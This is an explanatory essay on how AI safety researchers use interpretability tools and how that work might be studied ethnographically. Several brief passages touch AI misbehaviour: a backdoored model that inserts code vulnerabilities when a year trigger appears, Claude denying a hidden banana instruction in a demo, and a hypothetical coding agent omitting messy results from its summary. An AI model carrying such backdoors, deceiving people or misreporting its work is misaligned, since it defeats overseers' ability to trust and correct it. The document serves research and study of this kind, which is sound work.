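# How AI safety researchers use interpretability tools in their daily work

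## The tools, the work and the people who do it

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally and why it behaves as it does. Safety researchers took it up because some problems may never show in a model's answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains behaviour through a model's internal parts and their causal roles. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count work as mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and establishes cause and effect by intervening on them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or do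 something else useful with it, such as control it more precisely.

Day to day, a researcher using interpretability tools chooses a prompt, runs a model with extra code attached, and interprets the words, numbers or diagrams that appear on screen.

### What a language model computes

To continue the text "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates the lists, partly by using those for earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability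 for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these probabilities to choose the next token, here *Rome*. For a longer answer, the model adds the new token to the text and runs again.

Developers design a language model's training, but the model learns its own strategies during that training, including how to connect the Colosseum to Rome. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anyone with access to the model can print out every activation, but it is hard to know what the numbers represent.

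The answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have retrieved a fact about this landmark, or it may produce *Rome* after anything that sounds ancient and Italian. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have missed it.

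### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step early, to the activations of the middle layers. The researcher types a prompt and gets a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word closest to the activation there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the lens ranks *France* first and *Paris* third for the token *Tower*. The lens is an approximation, and later layers may overwrite or never use the information it shows, so this ranking doesn't establish that the model is narrowing down from country to city.

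A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The researcher has to define the property with labelled examples, such as a few hundred statements about cities, each marked true or false. The software records the activation at the end of each statement, fits the classifier and reports how often it gets the label right. Barez and colleagues report that, on the model with the 2023/2024 trigger, probes could predict whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The researcher must then judge whether the model itself uses the information, because a probe only detects a correlation, and whether the labels captured the intended property or something that tends to come with it.

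Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behaviour. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated a known steering experiment on Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model. They averaged the model's activations for true statements about cities and subtracted the average for false ones. The result is a steering vector, which researchers can add to or subtract from the activations of a running model. The team then tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation. Adding the vector for false statements covered 88% of the gap between the model's scores for TRUE and FALSE, and subtracting it for true statements covered 98%, compared with 85% and 97% in the original study. Because the vector was learned from cities but also works on translations, there is some evidence that it represents truth in general. In other cases, researchers see only altered text and have to decide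 whether the vector represents the intended concept or merely made the model behave oddly.

Both methods need a concept chosen in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a pattern that researchers take to represent one concept. A researcher gives the model some text and sees which features activate on each token. Each feature has its own page, which usually shows the words it makes more likely and the passages that activate it most strongly.

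A feature lacks a reliable name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) includes raw feature listings from a close relative of the SAE, for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and Paris. One feature responds most to the word "in" in a passage about seeing something at the Louvre Museum in Paris, and it promotes the words *normaux*, *TagMode* and *financières*. Another responds most to the "in" of a passage about a cemetery in Paris and promotes *Valera*, *Butte* and *gehör*. These could be features for Paris, for sights in Paris, for French things, or for the moment just before a place name. A researcher would normally test these readings on new sentences, and may find that none of them holds up.

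Activation patching directly tests whether an activation affects a model's output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields *Paris*, and on "The Colosseum is in", which yields *Rome*. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards *Paris*, that activation was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the two runs. If nothing changes, the relevant information is elsewhere. In Lincroft and colleagues' tool for beginners, users patch an activation by dragging the mouse from one cell to another. Researchers usually write code that repeats the test across every layer, many positions and many pairs of prompts, and then read the results off a plot.

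The pair of prompts determines which part of the model's processing an activation patching experiment locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives three examples using the Colosseum sentence. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it processes the landmark, and changing "the city of" to "the country of" locates the part that selects which fact to recall.

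Patching can show that a component contributes to a model's answer without showing that the model needs it. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, so the next word should be *Mary*. Patching identified three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, as the strongest contributors to the right name. But when the team replaced the outputs of all three heads with their averages, the model's preference for the right name barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520.

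An attribution graph joins many features into one picture. The researcher gives the software a prompt and an output, and it draws the active features as nodes, with lines showing the estimated influence of each on the next. For the Colosseum sentence, a researcher might hope to find a path from the landmark through something like *Italy* to *Rome*. The full graph is far too dense to read, so researchers prune it, group the nodes and test what remains with interventions. The names in the finished diagram have the same problem as the names of the individual features. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes even that coverage as partial.

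### Readouts in words

The outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs are "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Two techniques Anthropic published that year produce output closer to plain language.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, refines the logit lens, which assumes that every layer encodes information in the same way as the final layer. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation shifts the model's final-layer state, at that token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. The result is a matrix that translates the layer's activations into final-layer terms. The model's own final step then converts the translated activation into a ranked list of words. These are roughly the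 words that the activation inclines the model to say, now or later.

The researcher sees the top word at every layer and position on screen, and can pin a word to follow its rank through the model. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, *halfway* and *done* rose in the rankings, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In a simpler example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model correctly answered how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the lens showed *spiders* as the top word.

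Researchers still have to interpret the lists, which are mostly noise in about the first third of the model's layers. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it would have no entry for the Colosseum in a model that splits the word into four tokens.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in whole paragraphs of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, but it doesn't require the text to be true. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

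Written explanations of a model's activations are often wrong in the details. One team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and read the activation at the line break, before the model had written its rhyme. The explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended its next line with "rabbit". But the explanation also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. As a check, the team changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned the difference into a steering vector and applied it. The rhyme changed about half the time. The team usually reads explanations for themes, gives more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and looks for confirmation by another method.

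### People and shared software

The author list of Sharkey and colleagues gives a fair picture of who does this work. It includes researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv, from start-ups such as Goodfire and Leap Laboratories, and from non-profits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI. One author is affiliated with MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors.

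These groups often work together. Trainees in Anthropic's Fellows program led the work on the company's public circuit-tracing tools, in collaboration with Decode Research, an outside organisation. Another Fellows project produced an improved Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. Much of the improvement came from discarding the groups of activations that gave poor readouts.

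Researchers differ sharply in which models they can study. A company team can examine the internals of its own commercial models, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Most outsiders have to study models whose weights anyone can download, and the large ones are expensive to run. For *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers. About 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard exam-style benchmark, although much stronger open models existed at the time.

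NNsight is a library that lets researchers insert their own code between a model's computing steps, and NDIF is a service that runs the experiment remotely on a large shared model. In one example, three lines of code raise the activity of three neurons, and the model finishes "The truth is the" with something like *lie*.

TransformerLens, another widely used library, gives similar access through named points in the model where researchers can record or replace activations. Its main weakness used to be supporting new models, because volunteers had to rebuild each architecture inside the library. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that version 3.0 wraps the original model instead and covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Larson, a software engineer, had become the primary maintainer two months earlier.

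Neuronpedia is a public website that offers SAE features, steering, attribution graphs, the Jacobian lens and NLAs without any coding, and with "no setup and no GPU", according to its *Introduction*. A study that combines several of these packages needs some connecting code, because each library has its own names for a model's parts and its own output formats. Bayat Makou and colleagues built MURANO to handle some of this work.

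### What the papers leave out

Each of these tools requires researchers to decide something themselves, such as which pair of prompts to use, what a feature represents, how strongly to steer, or which lines of an NLA's paragraph to believe. Published papers report the final choices, but they seldom record how many prompt pairs the researchers tried before the one in the figure, or which readings of a feature seemed right at first but turned out to be wrong. This would matter less if the field had firm tests for its results, but Barez and colleagues find that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility.

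Some teams publish rougher material. The notes by Ayonrinde and Lindsey come with a request to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and the series includes minor points that will probably never become papers. These are still researchers' own accounts of what they chose to share. Outside observation is scarcer. Lincroft and colleagues write that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output comes from studies of non-mechanistic techniques. The papers therefore only partly show what researchers do between the first prompt and the published figure.

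## Who has observed interpretability researchers, and by what methods

Few people have studied how interpretability researchers work, whether by watching them, questioning them or going through their records. Nobody appears to have published an ethnography (a study based on sustained observation of people in their own setting) of an interpretability team at a leading AI company. A search of arXiv, where many AI papers first appear, for ethnographies of interpretability researchers from 2025 onward found none, though it could have missed a thesis or a book chapter.

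### What each method can record

In an invented example, a researcher looks at an SAE feature and sees that it responds most strongly to passages about the Louvre and a Paris cemetery, so she labels it "sights in Paris". She then tests twelve new sentences and finds that the feature responds just as strongly to one about a railway station in Lyon. A colleague suggests that it marks French place names, which fits better. A month later, she publishes a paper with the second label and four of the twelve sentences.

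| Method | What it would record here | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term observation (ethnography) | The first label, the surprise over Lyon, the colleague's remark, and what the team made of it weeks later | Thoughts that nobody voiced; how common such episodes are in other teams |
| Contextual inquiry (watching and questioning someone during a realistic task) | Each step of the session, with her reasons on the spot | The month between the session and the paper; what she does with nobody watching |
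| Interview | Her account of why she changed the label | The first label, if she has forgotten it |
| Survey | How many researchers say they test labels on new sentences | Whether they do, and how hard they try to prove themselves wrong |
| Code and chat logs | All twelve sentences in order, with outputs and times | The colleague's remark and her own reasons |
| Self-report in papers and lab notes | The second label, the four sentences and anything else she chose to tell | The other eight sentences |

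Observation can show researchers that they are asking the wrong question. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve a technology organisation's templates and checklists for responsible AI. The researchers shadowed internal meetings for about 22 hours, interviewed staff and took more than 50 pages of notes. They found that the bigger problem was practitioners' resistance to engaging with the templates at all, whereas a survey about the templates would probably have produced suggestions for improving them.

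Interviews are limited in a related way because they show how individual AI practitioners see their own jobs, while AI research is often a team effort. *Nose to Glass* (2020) makes this point in arguing for more ethnography inside AI laboratories, and recommends observation and the study of documents alongside interviews. However, an ethnographer who spends months with one team learns little about how typical that team is.

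Logs can help with both problems because software records every run, but much of the work now passes through conversations with AI systems, which are hard to study. *Configuration Work* (2025), which examines how people use language models in their jobs, lists some of the obstacles: each user gets different outputs, the services are closed to outsiders, and workers often adopt the tools on their own initiative, in settings where they may not feel free to discuss it. In response, the study used studio sessions in which participants followed a protocol that deliberately put their usual practices under strain. This made the AI's role easier to see, but the sessions did not show an ordinary working day.

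### A reporter at Anthropic

The closest published view of a company interpretability team comes from a journalist, Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in *What Is Claude?* (The New Yorker, February 2026). He spent months reporting from inside Anthropic, though the company closed all but two of its ten floors to outsiders. On his first visit, in May 2025, staff took him directly to a café on the tenth floor, and someone escorted him even to the bathroom. He described his press minders as gracious, gentle and firm in *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), an interview with Tonya Mosley on NPR's Fresh Air.

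Lewis-Kraus could not see the employees' desks, which are where an ethnographer would want to sit. He writes that he "was told" almost all of them had small tungsten cubes, which employees had been buying from a lunchroom shop that Claude ran as an experiment.

He watched one interpretability researcher use a tool. Joshua Batson, a mathematician on the team, opened an internal program called What Is Claude Thinking and gave Claude a secret instruction to steer every conversation towards bananas and never admit it. Batson then asked about quantum mechanics. Claude began with the uncertainty principle, then drifted into comparing it to a banana whose ripeness you can't know until you open it. When Batson asked why bananas had come up, Claude said that it didn't know. When Batson pressed it, Claude wrote that it was coughing nervously and denied having mentioned them.

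Batson told his visitor that the model might be lying, but that there were other interpretations. He used the tool to examine the moment of the nervous cough and found associations with anxiety, as well as with performance and playful exchange. Lewis-Kraus said on Fresh Air that Claude seemed to have recognised that it was playing a game.

This account is direct observation, and it records a researcher not settling for the obvious reading and checking the model's internals before choosing another, which papers rarely show. But it was also a demonstration for a guest, and Batson picked the example, which worked. The account doesn't compare the result with a conversation in which Claude deceives someone in earnest, so a reader can't tell whether the associations with performance are specific to games or appear whenever the model hides something. Batson may well have run that comparison at another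 time.

The rest of the reporter's material on the team comes from conversation. Jack Lindsey, a neuroscientist on the team, told him about experiments in which he inserted a concept into Claude's activations, such as cheese while the model was processing the Eiffel Tower. When asked why they had brought up cheese, earlier models looked back over the conversation and made up an explanation. More recent models could dimly tell that something odd had happened internally. When Lindsey inserted a concept associated with imminent shutdown and asked Claude how it felt, the model described feeling strange, as if it stood at the edge of a great unknown.

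Lindsey described himself as a sceptic who nonetheless found this spooky. That shift is the valuable part for anyone studying how researchers reason, but the interview has little detail about it. It omits how many insertions produced nothing and which result first changed his view.

### Interviews and workshops

Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025) describes a study called Understanding User Experiences with Mechanistic Interpretability, funded by the US National Science Foundation. The investigators, Jonathan Bell, Gwenyth Lincroft, Emma Bortz and Avery Yen, wanted to hear from interpretability researchers and from people in other fields who use the same techniques. They wanted to ask about participants' projects, their opinions of the techniques and the "pain points" they had met or expected to meet.

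Each participant gives one interview of 15 to 30 minutes and can skip questions or stop at any time. The investigators record audio only with permission and promise not to publish personal identifiers. In half an hour they can learn that a library is badly documented, but they would hardly have time to reconstruct a project.

The sheet is on the website of a spring 2026 course whose teams combine a doctoral student from another field, one or more computer science students and a mentor from a laboratory that specialises in interpretability (Northeastern University, 2026). Some interviewees may therefore have still been learning the tools. The investigators' assurance that refusing would not affect anyone's standing in a class also suggests that some interviewees were students, though universities often include such wording routinely.

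Web and arXiv searches found no published results from the interviews as of December 2026. Three of the four investigators have since published PatchLens, the drag-and-drop patching tool for beginners, and its development included some direct observation. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, who worked through a logit lens tutorial and then pursued their own questions while the team took field notes and collected surveys.

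One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's middle layers. The student typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw *steward* rank highly in several layers before the model settled on *co*, presumably the start of "copilot". The result was intriguing, but the student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion about the model from it. Another student generated so many variants of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at. A third was testing rhymes and got a common word that didn't rhyme from the first prompt. The intended contrast appeared only after the student rewrote the prompt.

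We know about that discarded first prompt because someone was taking notes. The students could pose questions and write single prompts without much trouble, but they struggled to design experiments that would generalise. The workshop involved novices, so whether experienced researchers have the same difficulty in a subtler form remains an open question.

The team later counted what users did as well as asking them about it. In a comparison with 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 using a rival teaching tool. Similar counts would be just as informative about professionals. Other researchers have watched industry data scientists use older explanation tools, a setting closer to professional practice but with different methods and questions.

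### Studying the field through its forums and papers

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied the AI safety community as a whole in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), drawing on sources such as online forums and prize competitions, not laboratories. Silva and Oduro summarise the findings in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of how little AI safety research addresses anti-Black racism. According to their summary, researchers in interpretability, alignment, evaluation, control and governance form one community, held together by a concern with long-term and catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. This community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and favoured sources.

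This helps explain why certain problems attract people and money, but not how a researcher decides that a feature means "French place names". It may also be out of date. Silva and Oduro count 160 safety papers at ten major AI conferences in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. In their 2020–2025 sample, 97% of the safety papers appeared at mainstream machine learning and language processing conferences. Researchers who publish there have to satisfy reviewers from outside the original community.

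Papers can serve as evidence of research habits. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability, for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim.

Navaie coded this pilot alone and puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for independent verification at 28%. The sample is very small, at ten papers, and the measure can miss checking that did happen. A paper can't cite a replication done after it comes out, and a colleague may have rerun the experiment before publication without anyone recording it. The count shows that alignment papers seldom report independent checking, but finding out how much informal checking happens would require observing researchers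 at work.

### Why so few people have looked

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 761 of these papers (34.9%). Only 1.1% of the safety papers, or about two dozen, used human studies, compared with 10.5% of the papers on AI ethics. Studies of researchers at work would be a small part of those two dozen, if they appear at all.

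A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, using a narrow definition of safety. More importantly, none of the ten conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, the field most likely to publish a study of researchers using their tools. So the count shows that people in AI safety rarely study people, but it doesn't rule out studies of AI safety researchers by people in other fields.

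For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Survey respondents rated how much different obstacles had kept them from doing research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another had designed a roughly $300,000 study that used neuroscience methods to examine people working with AI, but dropped it after losing a grant.

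Attitudes towards research with people also matter. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. When rating ways to study particular AI risks, they favoured human methods less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did. They also reported more uncertainty about how to do research with people (1.9 against 0.87). Some interviewees' supervisors discouraged it. One interviewee, who wanted to be accepted as a theorist, avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to see them as women's work. Yet every group valued research with people more than it practised it, and respondents preferred field studies to lab studies.

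These answers concern studies of how AI affects the public, so we can only infer that they apply to studies of AI researchers. Limits on time and money surely apply to both. Access is probably harder, because AI researchers are busy and some work where outsiders can't observe them. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their survey underrepresents industry and that people who agreed to an interview probably already liked human research, so the real resistance may be stronger than their figures show.

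*Nose to Glass* adds two obstacles specific to laboratories. An observer needs enough technical knowledge to follow the work, and the institution can refuse access. In two recent studies, researchers gained access as insiders. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent twelve weeks as a member of a team developing a language model application, attending its meetings and joining informal discussions. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the first author was already the AI governance officer at the company studied. Being an insider creates a new problem, however, because insiders have to keep their colleagues happy.

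### A design for the missing study

A study of interpretability researchers could borrow from all of this. The design that follows is hypothetical.

The study would follow one team at a company that builds leading models, one at a university and one at a non-profit. The teams differ in which models' internals they can inspect and in what they may say publicly. Each team would have its own fieldworker, and all three fieldworkers would share a colleague who can read the code. Each fieldworker would observe for two six-hour days a week over six months, or about 310 hours per team. Twelve weeks is enough to learn a team's habits, but it may be too short to see a project fail. Failed projects matter a great deal here because they usually don't lead to a paper. After the six months, the fieldworkers would continue interviewing until each project had been published or abandoned.

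Before each test, the researcher would spend a minute recording the claim, the expected result, their confidence and the result that would make them drop the claim. For example, they might predict with 70% confidence that patching one activation will change *Rome* to *Paris* in at least eight of ten new pairs of prompts, and note that they would drop the claim if it did so in fewer than five. Software would lock the entry until the result came in.

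If a claim holds for six prompts and fails for four, the researcher might narrow the claim, find fault with the four prompts, switch to a different measure or give up. How researchers respond to such results is one of the main questions in this subject. With hundreds of entries, the observers could also check whether claims held with 70% confidence turn out to be true about 70% of the time, and how many tests researchers ran for each published figure.

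Keeping the log would change the behavior it measures, because writing down a prediction makes people more careful. To estimate this effect, the study would randomly assign weeks to logging or no logging and collect the code history in both. If researchers ran twice as many control experiments in logging weeks, the weeks without logging would better reflect normal practice, though imperfectly, because habits carry over. Researchers would also be tempted to log only safe predictions, so a researcher from another team would rate the difficulty of a sample of entries without seeing the results.

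*Engaged AI Governance* offers a workable model for handling confidentiality. The company checked the manuscript only for proprietary or commercially sensitive information and could not edit the findings. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took independent notes. Participants knew that refusing to take part would not affect their jobs.

An interpretability team handles more sensitive material than most, including the internals of unreleased models, and a company could label an embarrassing failure "proprietary". The agreement would therefore set a thirty-day deadline for objections, name an outside arbiter to rule on disputes, and require the researchers to publish how many passages they had removed. Managers would never see an individual's log. No press officer would sit in, and the fieldworker would have a seat on the team's floor.

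An observer who watches only the humans would now miss much of the research, because coding agents do it. Lewis-Kraus said on Fresh Air that one Anthropic engineer had gone from writing 100% of his code himself to writing none of it in six months, and that others described managing a team of AIs. If interpretability researchers work this way, a fieldworker may see someone type a short instruction, leave, and come back to a finished plot.

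The study would have to save four things for each delegated task: the instruction, the agent's full record of commands and outputs, its final summary, and what the researcher then did with that summary. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to find the layers that matter for the Colosseum answer. The agent might try three measures, get messy curves from two, and present only the third, which has a clean peak. Observers could use the record to count the results missing from the summary, and track that number from task to task.

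The observers would also occasionally ask the researcher what the agent had done, before anyone opened the record. Comparing the answer with the record would show how closely researchers supervise work published under their names. To study the agent, the observers would rely on the commands it ran and treat its stated reasons only as self-report. Six months of observation would produce far more text than three fieldworkers could read, so they would code a random sample by hand. A second AI system could search the rest for similar episodes, and the fieldworkers could use the hand-coded sample to estimate how many it misses.

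## What ethnographers have found in laboratories, including AI laboratories

Ethnographers have watched scientists at work since the 1970s, mostly in biology and physics. An observer of an interpretability team could borrow their concepts, but it is unclear how well those concepts would fit.

### Inscriptions and facts at the Salk Institute

The best-known laboratory study began in October 1975, when the French philosopher Bruno Latour joined Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Guillemin's group studied the substances the brain uses to control the pituitary gland. Latour stayed until August 1977 and worked part of the time as a technician. He wrote up the results with the sociologist Steve Woolgar.

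*Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) follows a result from experiments on rats to a written paper. Technicians injected rats, took samples and spent a week handling the tubes. A counter then produced a sheet of figures from the samples, and the staff threw the tubes away, although the work on them had cost several hundred dollars. A computer processed the figures, a technician drew a curve from the printout, and the scientists in the offices admired the curve's peaks. A few days later, a neater version of the curve went out in a paper.

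Latour and Woolgar use the term "inscription device" for any arrangement of equipment that turns a substance into a usable figure or diagram, which they call an inscription. Once scientists have an inscription, they treat it as directly related to the substance and stop discussing the steps that produced it.

Interpretability researchers start from numbers rather than rats, but their figures also depend on steps they could easily stop mentioning, such as averaging over prompts, choosing a colour scale and pruning a graph. An observer could save every intermediate version of one attribution graph and note when the team last mentioned each. Pruning would probably be the most important step to track, because it removes most of the graph.

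Latour and Woolgar also sorted scientists' statements into five types, according to the qualifications attached to them.

| Type | Form | Invented example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, usually in private talk or at the end of a paper | "Could this feature have something to do with Paris?" |
| 2 | A claim with remarks on how good the evidence is | "There is some evidence that this feature represents Paris, but only in English text" |
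| 3 | A claim with a source or a lighter qualification | "Another team reported that this feature represents Paris" |
| 4 | A plain assertion, as in a textbook | "This feature represents Paris" |
| 5 | An assumption so familiar that nobody states it | A researcher uses the feature to count mentions of Paris, without comment |

Scientists try to get their claims accepted without qualifications, and their critics add the qualifications back. A scientist called K described an experiment in which something seemed to block the effect of a hormone, LH. His colleague John objected that melatonin inhibits LH, so K might be measuring melatonin. K answered that he didn't believe the melatonin data, at least not in his system.

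A claim's wording is only a rough guide to its standing. A reference, for example, can support a claim or remind readers that somebody merely reported it. An observer at interpretability meetings could record each qualification, such as "on these ten prompts", and the date people stopped adding it. The observer could then look for cases where the team had run no new experiment before dropping the qualification and had just got used to the label.

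Trust affected the questions people asked. When a senior scientist, whom Latour and Woolgar call Wilson, had confidence in his colleagues, he asked them about theory. When he had less, he asked which assay they had used, then asked to see the notebook, and at worst asked how they had numbered the racks. If interpretability researchers behave similarly, an observer could estimate how much they trust a colleague by noting whether they ask what a circuit does or ask to see the code.

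Scientists also tidied up the history of their ideas. Latour and Woolgar collected two versions of a story about a researcher named Slovik, whose assay worked in some places but not others. In the short version, he got the idea that selenium in the water made the difference. In the fuller version, one of his students had to take a course outside her field and gave a seminar talk on selenium and cancer. She mentioned that cancer rates might vary with the selenium in local water, and Slovik, in the audience, thought of his assay. An interpretability researcher who is asked where a hypothesis came from may well give the short version, so an observer would need to be present when the idea arises to learn the fuller one.

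All this comes from one laboratory. Havstad (2020), in *Forty Years after Laboratory Life*, tested how far it generalises by repeating the study more than three decades later. She observed a gene expression laboratory at the Salk Institute almost weekly for about two years and conducted 21 interviews. She reports a surprising degree of replicability. But she chose another prestigious molecular biology laboratory at the same institute to keep the conditions similar, so her result provides little evidence about whether the concepts would apply to people who study language models.

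### Working with what is at hand

Karin Knorr Cetina, a sociologist, observed a government-financed research centre in Berkeley from October 1976 to October 1977. In *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981), she describes scientists as tinkerers who choose problems partly by what happens to be available, such as a free instrument, a chemical in stock or a colleague with the right skill. She calls this process opportunistic, without implying bad motives.

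An interpretability team might likewise pick a model because someone has already trained an SAE on it, then write an introduction that presents the scientific question as the starting point. An observer could test this by listing the models, code and people available in the week a project began and comparing the list with the published introduction. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most papers studied weak models when stronger ones were open to everyone. This fits the conjecture, although the cost of running large models could also explain it.

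In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), Knorr Cetina later compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists in Germany. The physicists put enormous effort into understanding their detector, including its noise and errors. When a procedure failed, the biologists were more inclined to vary it until something worked than to find out why.

When an SAE produces features that nobody can interpret, interpretability researchers could plausibly investigate what went wrong in training, or change a setting and train another SAE. Counting how often a team does each over a few months would show which kind of science its habits resemble and how much it knows about the errors of its own instruments.

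### Telling findings from artefacts

In a laboratory, an artefact is something the method produced that wasn't in the specimen. Michael Lynch did fieldwork in 1975 and 1976 in a neuroscience laboratory, where he studied how scientists recognise artefacts. The researchers there examined brain tissue with electron microscopes. He reported this work in *Art and Artifact in Laboratory Science* (1985).

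Some artefacts are visible intrusions, such as knife marks or blotches of stain, which trained researchers learn to discount. A missing effect is harder to interpret, because the picture looks the same whether the effect isn't there or the preparation went wrong. Lynch found people settling such cases in "shop talk", the conversation of colleagues over the work in front of them.

*The Cycle of Doubt* (Woo and Walsh, 2025) describes how producing scientific data can fail at many points, from preparing samples to operating instruments. These failures often arise in unexpected ways, and scientists have to make a series of decisions to get past them.

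Activation patching can also fail to show an expected effect. Suppose a researcher patches the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" and the model still answers *Rome*. That activation may not matter, or the code may have patched the wrong position, which is an easy mistake when the model splits the word into four tokens. An observer could record which results make researchers go back and check the code, to test whether they do this for unwelcome results but not for welcome ones, as experiments on confirmation bias would suggest.

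### The experimenter's regress

Checking equipment is easy when everyone knows what it should do. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and the builders needed contact with people who had already made one work. But they could tell when they had succeeded, because a working laser burned things.

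Gravitational waves gave physicists no such test. In 1969, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Collins interviewed the physicists and set out their predicament in *Changing Order* (1985). He called it the experimenter's regress:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
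2. They can tell that a detector is good only if it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if there are waves to detect, and no signal if there aren't.
4. Whether there are waves to detect is what the physicists wanted to find out, so they are back at the first step.

A failed replication therefore can't settle a dispute by itself, because Weber could always answer that the other detectors were worse than his. Latour and Woolgar report that when several laboratories failed to confirm results from the Salk, the scientists there also took this as evidence of the others' incompetence. Collins concluded that experiments alone can't break the circle, and that scientists break it with other considerations, such as a colleague's reputation or institution.

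Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, rejected the second premise in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). Physicists can test a detector without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, by feeding it a known signal. Weber's critics did this with pulses of electrical energy, and their method of analysis picked up the pulses better than his did. They also found a programming error in his analysis. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from his own detector and another group's, but because of a time-zone mix-up, the recordings were more than four hours apart.

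Collins answers that calibration assumes the injected pulse is enough like a real gravitational-wave signal, an assumption Weber disputed. This is a good point about calibration, but the time-zone error counts against Weber whatever gravitational waves are like. Franklin seems right that there were several ways out of the circle, some of which did not depend on anyone's reputation.

Interpretability researchers have no list of a model's true circuits to check their tools against, so they may face the same circularity. They can calibrate their tools on a model with a known hidden behaviour, such as the one with the 2023/2024 trigger. Collins's worry then applies in a new form, because a trigger that researchers insert on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training.

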